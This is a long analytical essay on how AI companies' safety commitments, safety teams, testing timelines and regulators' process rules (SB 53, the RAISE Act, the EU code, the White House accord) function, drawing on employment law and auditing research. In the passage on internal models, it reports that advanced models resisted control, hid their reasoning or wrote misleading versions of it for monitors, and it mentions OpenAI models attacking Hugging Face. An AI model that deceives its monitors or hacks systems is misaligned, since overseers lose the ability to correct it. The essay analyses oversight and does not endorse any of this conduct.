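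Anthropic counted two goals as met in April, but meeting them could not show any change in risk, because a company can start a project that fails or finish a report that nobody acts on. Anthropic had also said it was "highly confident" of reaching both, so they were hardly ambitious. But it presented them as first steps, so it is fairer to judge them by what followed.

The data report concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic does not store, which makes misuse harder to detect. In May the company decided not to set a further goal because it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models and thought its internal processes would supply enough pressure. This may have been the best possible result of the report, but it meant outsiders could no longer follow the work's progress.

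The security projects produced more concrete results. According to Anthropic, it first postponed part of the work from May to September to concentrate on the many ordinary security improvements that Karnofsky thought it had neglected. By October it had prototypes of a highly isolated research environment, though without much of the planned physical security. It also had a system for checking that a model's output comes from the right weights. While developing this system, Anthropic began attaching verifiable signatures to all of its internal model traffic, which caught one rare and harmless error. The signatures are a real safeguard, but nobody could have known from the April announcement whether Anthropic would ever build them.

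The goal on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, ended less satisfactorily. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It then stopped running the check routinely, and a later repeat also found nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have missed problems. Planting some unsuitable examples in the sample would have helped to tell which. Anthropic also admitted testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

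After retiring the goal, Anthropic said it needed time to think about which alignment goals would be most effective. For the moment, the Roadmap's only remaining promise on alignment was to keep the public constitution up to date. Retiring the goal could be an honest response to a poor choice of goal, or the kind of retreat Anthropic had said it would try to avoid. Because Anthropic published its explanation, outsiders can at least see the shortfall and argue about it.

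Of the five goals, only the contest with the bounty hunters required Anthropic to outperform somebody else. One of the new policy goals is weaker than any of those five. It commits the company to publish, by January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one, so the company can miss the goal only by publishing neither.

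### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

In November 2026 Anthropic made the kind of finding that Karnofsky had worried about. Its policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice the normal rate. The second route also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

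Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for combined growth of 9 times. At double the rate, combined growth in a year would be about 81 times (9 × 9).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had occurred in the past. In the amended version of 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also dropped a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

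The original rule required Anthropic to pause if a threshold was crossed before its safeguards were ready. In November, several safeguards that the current policy attaches to this threshold were still unfinished. For example, Anthropic had given itself until 1 January 2027 to set up central records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic had said in its Roadmap that AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027, so the finding came slightly earlier than planned. But the finding relied on future models, and the company may finish the safeguards before those models exist. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

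This fits Karnofsky's argument that people make uncomfortable findings more readily when the consequences are mild, but the support is weak because other pressures pushed the same way. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal liability, and five days earlier METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. The definition had also changed more than once. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that it would not count AI as having crossed the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold was meant to detect accelerating self-improvement. That makes sense, but every such clarification is also a chance to move the threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how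 much the wording was influenced by whether the threshold was likely to be crossed.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

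These clauses shift the pressure to a different finding. A company that does not want to stop can now conclude that a rival is close behind, instead of having to conclude that its own model is safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Companies guard the details of unreleased models, so a clause that requires "clear evidence" about them may seldom take effect. Mowshowitz similarly complains that, in the rest of the policy, Anthropic promises good arguments but also decides which arguments are good.

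OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause that works in the opposite direction, letting the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a careless rival's level, but not from staying only just above it. The clause resembles the exit in Anthropic's second version, but usefully adds a minimum level of protection.

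Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved closer to this position a year later, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations. All three companies have a fair point about filters, because attackers can switch models. The argument is weaker for safeguards against accidents inside a company's own systems, because a company's negligence there is no less dangerous when its rivals are negligent too.

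A company can also delay a release voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic put off releasing its newest model to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that companies needed to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely.

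The six-week delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back a model once competition grew fierce. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at serious cost, and this delay may or may not qualify. The delay is poor evidence about the policy, because no published threshold determined its length or the conditions for ending it. Whether Anthropic delays the next such model will depend on who inside the company can insist on it.

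## How safety teams lose authority, time and resources

To delay a model, a safety team has to find something wrong with it and persuade someone who has the power to hold it back. Finding problems takes computing power and time with the model, and persuasion depends on whom the team reports to. A company can reduce the team's computing power or time, or change whom it reports to, without changing its stated goal. OpenAI has the fullest public record of this, because it has repeatedly set up, merged and closed safety teams since 2023, and several of the people involved have talked about it.

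### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale, so they needed a great many chips. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

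OpenAI's safety team never got close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised, according to six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. A 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

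Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the promise is read. It offered 20% of the computing power the company had secured "to date", which meant by July 2023, although OpenAI was sure to buy more. The promise also covered the whole problem of superintelligence alignment, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

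To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled it every year. Each percentage is a share of the company's total computing power that year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

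On the last reading, a team with 1% of the chips in its first year was on schedule. Karnofsky wanted safety promises that would embarrass a company that fell short, but OpenAI's promise set no yearly amounts, so nobody could say in 2024 how far behind the company was. The refused requests for chips are stronger evidence, since they show how managers ranked the team's work against other uses of the same chips. Every research group wants more chips, and OpenAI's managers may have thought the team's ideas did not justify them. But the company had publicly called the problem the team was working on one of the most important of our time, and it did not answer Kahn's questions.

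The team's budget also depended heavily on Sutskever. Kahn's sources agreed that he was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said it became harder for the team to get chips after that, though another said it had been hard from the start.

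Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, about ten months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and they put more weight on studying models in development than on theories about future ones. They announced this change of approach, which was defensible, but did not explain what would happen to the rest of the 20% of compute promised to the team.

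### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people can. It broke up in late 2024, around the time its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Rosie Campbell, a former member, described the end of the team in May 2026 as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that members could look for other jobs at the company, but that she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted to do, so she left. (The same report has her placing the end of Superalignment at that time too, but Kahn had reported it in May.)

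Musk's lawyers called Campbell to support their case, and she had an obvious interest in showing that her team's work was valuable. Her account still shows that a company can stop doing a team's work while keeping all of its members, so checking for job losses is not enough to tell whether the work continues.

Fortune (2024) listed eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. Some of them continued their work elsewhere. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, so the departures did not necessarily weaken safety research as a whole.

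OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The closure was probably less serious than Gizmodo's description of the team as apparently the successor to Superalignment suggests. OpenAI called the team a support function that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* notes that the company had a separate team for technical alignment research. The Mission Alignment team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later.

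### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement under Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

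Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the company's reasons in a memo that Wired obtained and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarised. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also said publicly that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also gone by mid-August, after less than a year. Senior staff outside safety were leaving too, so these departures may have had causes unrelated to safety.

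In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had created the team in 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, and later acknowledged in the article that this was a mistake. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

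The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on most of the arrangement. Separate senior people are responsible for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that another leads work on AI that improves itself. The Financial Times reported that these people sit within existing teams. OpenAI said they all report to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

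Constantin concluded that no single team now has an overall view. OpenAI says Jain does, but one manager with several specialists is not the same as a team whose members argue over each other's results. Some dangers also span more than one subject. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and hiding its actions may be more dangerous than a specialist in either subject would conclude alone.

### Closer to decisions, or easier to overrule

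The case for integrating safety teams into research is strong in principle. Researchers decide what data to train on and which behaviour to reward long before anyone schedules a release. A safety team that doesn't see a model until it is finished is in the same position as the ethics staff whom product teams consulted too late. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took a similar view of OpenAI's 2024 decision to move Superalignment's researchers into its main research organisation. He granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

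One argument against making a single executive responsible for both safety and progress is that she can settle conflicts between them herself, and the people above her may never learn that there was a disagreement. If each had its own head, the two would have to take the disagreement to someone more senior. Longer reporting lines also keep concerns from reaching senior leaders. If each manager passes on 70% of the serious objections they receive, to use an invented figure, only 34% (0.7³) get past three managers, even if none of them is trying to suppress anything.

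OpenAI also has a board committee that has been able to delay releases since September 2024, and the Preparedness team never made the final decision anyway. But the committee can act only on the information it receives. In the Musk trial, the former OpenAI director Natasha McCauley testified that the board in 2023 had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. She was describing an earlier board, whose members had been in open conflict with Altman. Her testimony still shows why directors need safety staff who can report to them without going through the executives who want the release.

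A record of safety staff's objections, with the date of each one, who decided it and what changed, would be more useful than a count of blocked releases for judging which reading of the merger is right. Blocked releases should be rare under both readings, either because safety staff fix problems during training or because they have lost their power. If integration works, most objections should come early and lead to changes in training, whereas if safety staff have lost their power, objections should pile up just before launch and end as caveats in the system card. It would also help to know who sets safety researchers' pay and how many days they had with the version that OpenAI released.

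OpenAI has published no such record. It has published unflattering findings since the merger, including the one about GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, so its staff can still find problems and disclose them. These disclosures don't show whether staff could stop a release over a problem they found. Banks offer better evidence on this than any AI company does, because researchers have measured the effects of giving bank risk officers more independence.

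### Boeing's employees and the regulator

Aviation has a well-studied case of safety staff who depend on the company they check. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing appoint some of its own employees to certify, on the agency's behalf, that aircraft designs meet the rules. It does so because these employees know the aircraft well and the agency does not have enough experts to do all the work itself. The argument for putting AI safety staff among the researchers is the same.

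Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. Congress ordered an independent review, and an expert panel published its findings in February 2024 after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducting over 250 interviews.

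By then Boeing had changed the reporting lines so that these employees no longer answered to the managers of the business they were checking. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decided whom Boeing would lay off temporarily. Senior managers and other employees had different ideas of the company's safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report concerns without consequences. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage staff to speak up but had more work to do.

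The panel studied one company and did not measure whether the new reporting lines made aircraft safer, so its findings are evidence about pressure on staff more than about accidents. They are relevant to OpenAI because Boeing's employees had two protections that an AI safety researcher who objects to a launch usually lacks: they acted for a government agency that could take the work away from Boeing, and they had detailed rules to cite when a manager disagreed.

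### Days to test a model

Even a safety team with an independent manager can run out of time. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week. People familiar with the launch said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the company was rethinking how it did the tests.

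In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Former employees also worried that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical, that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that it had tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

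A simple model helps to weigh the point about efficiency. If testers come across a particular problem after an average of τ days, and are equally likely to find it on any day until they do, then the chance that they find it within t days is:

chance of finding the problem = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

If a problem takes an average of 30 days to find, six months of testing gives a more than 99% chance of finding it, while one week gives a 21% chance. If automation makes the search ten times faster, one week gives a 90% chance. So OpenAI's reply could be entirely right for problems that software can search for. It is less convincing for problems that people notice only after using a model for weeks, because automated tests mainly check for problems somebody has already thought of.

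Both newspapers relied heavily on anonymous sources, but a 2026 memo by Chen, who runs OpenAI's research, confirms that release cycles have shortened a great deal. If a company halves the time between releases, its safety team must double its capacity or halve its work on each model to keep up. A shorter test may be adequate for a model that differs little from the last one.

### Automated risk reviews at Meta

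A company can also shorten reviews by replacing human reviewers with software. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Until then, staff had reviewed changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them.

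Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought many reviews could sensibly be streamlined, but said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers do not judge them on privacy.

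Automation may well be better for routine changes, because an AI reviewer doesn't get tired and human reviewers who spend all day approving trivial changes have less attention for the serious ones. But somebody must decide which changes are low-risk before anyone has reviewed them, and in this process much of the information comes from the people who want to launch. Meta's audits could test whether that works if human reviewers assessed a random sample of the automated approvals without seeing the original decision. If they examined 500 and thought 10 should have been blocked, that 2% rate would mean about 200 bad approvals in every 10,000.

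Under Meta's former system, human reviewers could ask questions the product team had not expected, which a questionnaire does not allow. They could also delay a launch if the answers did not satisfy them. Product teams presumably disliked this, and some of the delays must have been pointless, but it gave reviewers a small amount of power that did not depend on persuading a vice-president.

### Doubts about the strongest models

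By late 2026, some AI company staff doubted that more testing before release would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

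Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. These accounts are good evidence of a dispute, but two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them, and the most worried people may be the most willing to talk to a reporter.

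Executives had publicly raised some of the same concerns. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had written that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its newest model.

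One option under debate was for companies to keep future frontier models internal and sell only products built with them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But a safety team whose main power is to delay releases would have far fewer to delay, while the company's staff kept using the model for research and engineering. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased models, so not releasing them would not have prevented it. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow time for better security. A safety team that wanted to force such a delay would need authority over the computing budget months before anyone proposed a launch date.

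## How laws, ratings and audits fix existing procedures in place

A law can give safety staff some of the authority their employer withholds, because a manager will think harder about overruling a colleague who can cite a legal duty. But lawmakers have to define that duty, and if they don't know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, they are likely to require what careful companies already do. The companies' early guesses then become the legal standard. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in American employment law.

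### How employers shaped the law on discrimination

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It did not define discrimination or specify how employers could prove they had treated people fairly. Employers therefore knew staff could sue them, but not what would count as a good defence.

Employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s by creating procedures such as grievance hearings, written rules against discrimination and formal staff evaluations. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the spread of these procedures through 52 organisations. She concluded that the laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, so employers began offering staff a version of the due process that courts provide.

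Personnel managers and employment lawyers then recommended the procedures to other employers as good practice. They presented grievance hearings as protection against lawsuits before judges generally accepted them as protection. These advisers had a stake in employers' fear of the courts, because it made employers need them more.

Judges gave legal weight to employers' grievance procedures only after those procedures were already in use. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not escape liability for sexual harassment simply by having a grievance procedure and a policy against discrimination. In 1998 it gave employers a defence in some cases of harassment by supervisors, if the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Judges still have to ask whether the procedure was any good, but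 it is easier to note that one existed.

Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It measured how often judges showed deference, meaning that they inferred from the mere presence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little power, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe.

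A follow-up, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures uncritically. This finding may overstate the procedures' effect, since a judge who already thinks an employee's case is weak might cite the grievance policy as one more reason to dismiss it. Court opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle, and neither study measured how much discrimination took place. The studies are good evidence that judges came to accept the procedures as proof, but not that the procedures were useless.

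The finding about unobservable attributes is the most relevant to AI. A court or regulator cannot observe the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so it will be tempted to look at the company's paperwork instead. AI companies also wrote their procedures at an earlier stage of lawmaking than employers did. Anthropic published its framework two years before any American state required one, so legislators had a finished example to copy.

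### Auditing the controls

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors seldom inspect the work itself. A modern organisation does too much for an outsider to examine, so the auditor checks its system of control, for example whether managers have written procedures, assigned responsibility and kept records. Power called this the control of control. The organisation has to produce records that an auditor can check, and this changes how it works.

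Facebook's privacy programme, for example, had to undergo outside assessments every two years under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. The accounting firm PwC concluded that, in the two years to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data could have come from as many as 87 million people.

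PwC may have correctly assessed the controls that Facebook had set up, whereas users cared about where their data had gone. Auditing a system is still worthwhile if the system prevents the harm, but like the outside reviews of Anthropic's policy, such an audit covers procedures and not outcomes.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further than Power and proposes that more regulation can reduce an organisation's control over its AI. Frimpong argues that as compliance, legal, ethics and audit departments multiply, each gains some say over a system and none can act decisively. The idea is plausible, but the paper is purely conceptual and presents its propositions as a guide for future research. Much of it concerns banks and hospitals that buy AI from outside suppliers and cannot see how it works, which hardly applies to frontier developers because they build their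 own models. The argument about divided authority might still apply to them, and a company could check it by recording whether the time from finding a problem to deciding what to do grows as it adds committees.

### What the AI rules ask for

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, tests for them, chooses its safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally.

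The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about how it follows its framework. The law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide what it promises. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A company can also change its framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The law may even encourage vague promises, since a company is less likely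 to break them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned companies from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows California's and drops the ban. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

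The ban on unreasonable risk was the closest either state came to requiring a result. But a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and the obvious way to do that is to look at what other developers do. Edelman's process could therefore have recurred even under a law that did not mention company frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with advice from companies and others, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework, look for risks beyond a fixed list, give regulators a report on each model before release and, in most cases, use independent outside evaluators. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk,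 and must not go ahead with a model that doesn't meet those criteria.

European regulators have stronger powers than the American states. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also examine a developer's model directly and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. If the Commission has enough skilled staff, these powers allow it to judge a company on more than how well its framework is written.

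The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to police themselves, as Trump said they should. He called the accord morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors who receive all the reports. Banks organise their risk management similarly. The accord also comes close to specifying a result, by saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

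*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December they are to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before the standards exist, and would then have to help decide what to check or wait a month for the standards.

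| Rule | Documents | Processes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, report on each model, incident reports | Follow the company's own framework | None set by the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much the same | None set by the state |
| EU code of practice | Framework, report on each model, incident reports | Assess and reduce risks, usually with outside evaluators | Risk must be acceptable by criteria the company sets |
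| White House accord | Roadmap for technical controls | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No unintended hacking, with no agreed measure |

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complains that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The other three also leave companies this freedom, though to a lesser degree. The accord's deadlines are useful because outsiders can tell whether a company has met them, but a company that already has a safety team can meet the first deadline without changing anything.

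Advisers have also begun to act as personnel managers and lawyers did in Edelman's account. Five weeks after the signing, the accounting and consulting firm EY published guidance for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance services, asked in Fortune who would audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though the answer could bring her firm business. If such firms settle on a common checklist before anyone knows which checks reduce risk, later regulators may find it easier to adopt the checklist than to question it.

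### Grades for published policies

Ratings put pressure on companies even without a law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies from A to F. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received grades around D.

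The experts worked mainly from public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire. They graded safety frameworks almost entirely on published policies, and governance on facts such as a company's legal structure and whether it had published its whistleblowing policy. For risk assessment, they considered which dangerous abilities a company reported testing and whether outsiders had taken part. These grades therefore depend heavily on what a company discloses, as do the scores for the 2023 White House commitments.

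Published documents are the right evidence for the information sharing area because it measures what companies publish. The current harms area included safety benchmark results, so it depended partly on how models behaved. Those benchmarks can have the weaknesses of any test score, but a company cannot improve its results on them by rewriting a policy.

Suppose all six areas count equally, with an A worth 4 points and a C worth 2. A company that moves from C to A on information sharing alone raises its average by a third of a point, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. Greater openness is worth rewarding because it helps outsiders find problems, but readers may take the better grade to mean that the company's models have become safer.

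However, the experts considered more than paperwork. Several companies had published a great deal about existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's, but none scored above a D on it. A grader who knows the subject can read a long plan and decide that it would not work.

Alaga and colleagues foresaw some of these difficulties when they designed their rubric for grading frameworks. They warned that graders may disagree because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that the rubric treats all the criteria as equally important when they probably aren't. They suggested three ways of using it. Independent researchers could fill in a survey, or they could grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise the grades. The third option is for an auditor to do the grading with access to confidential information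 and key staff. The first two methods mostly improve judgements about what a company has published. An audit could also reveal whether staff do what the documents say, but it is the only method that a company can easily prevent by refusing access.

### Why a regulator might still require a process

Requiring documents and processes may be the best a regulator can do, even if they seem a poor substitute for results. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguish three things a regulator can require. It can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter; limit an outcome, such as tonnes of pollution; or make firms study their own risks and write and follow a plan to reduce them. They argue that planning rules make most sense when outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all. Both conditions hold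 for catastrophic AI risk.

Punishing companies after a catastrophe would not solve the problem either, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion could lose at most a tenth of the damage, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. If it considered only its own losses, it would refuse to spend $500 million a year to remove the risk, even though the public would gain from it. A rule that applies before the damage occurs avoids this weakness.

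There is also some evidence that planning rules work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) covers just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some in states that required pollution-prevention plans. Plants under these rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. The result was sensitive to how she treated plants whose releases were too small to report, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. By contrast, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, did not reduce its members' pollution on average.

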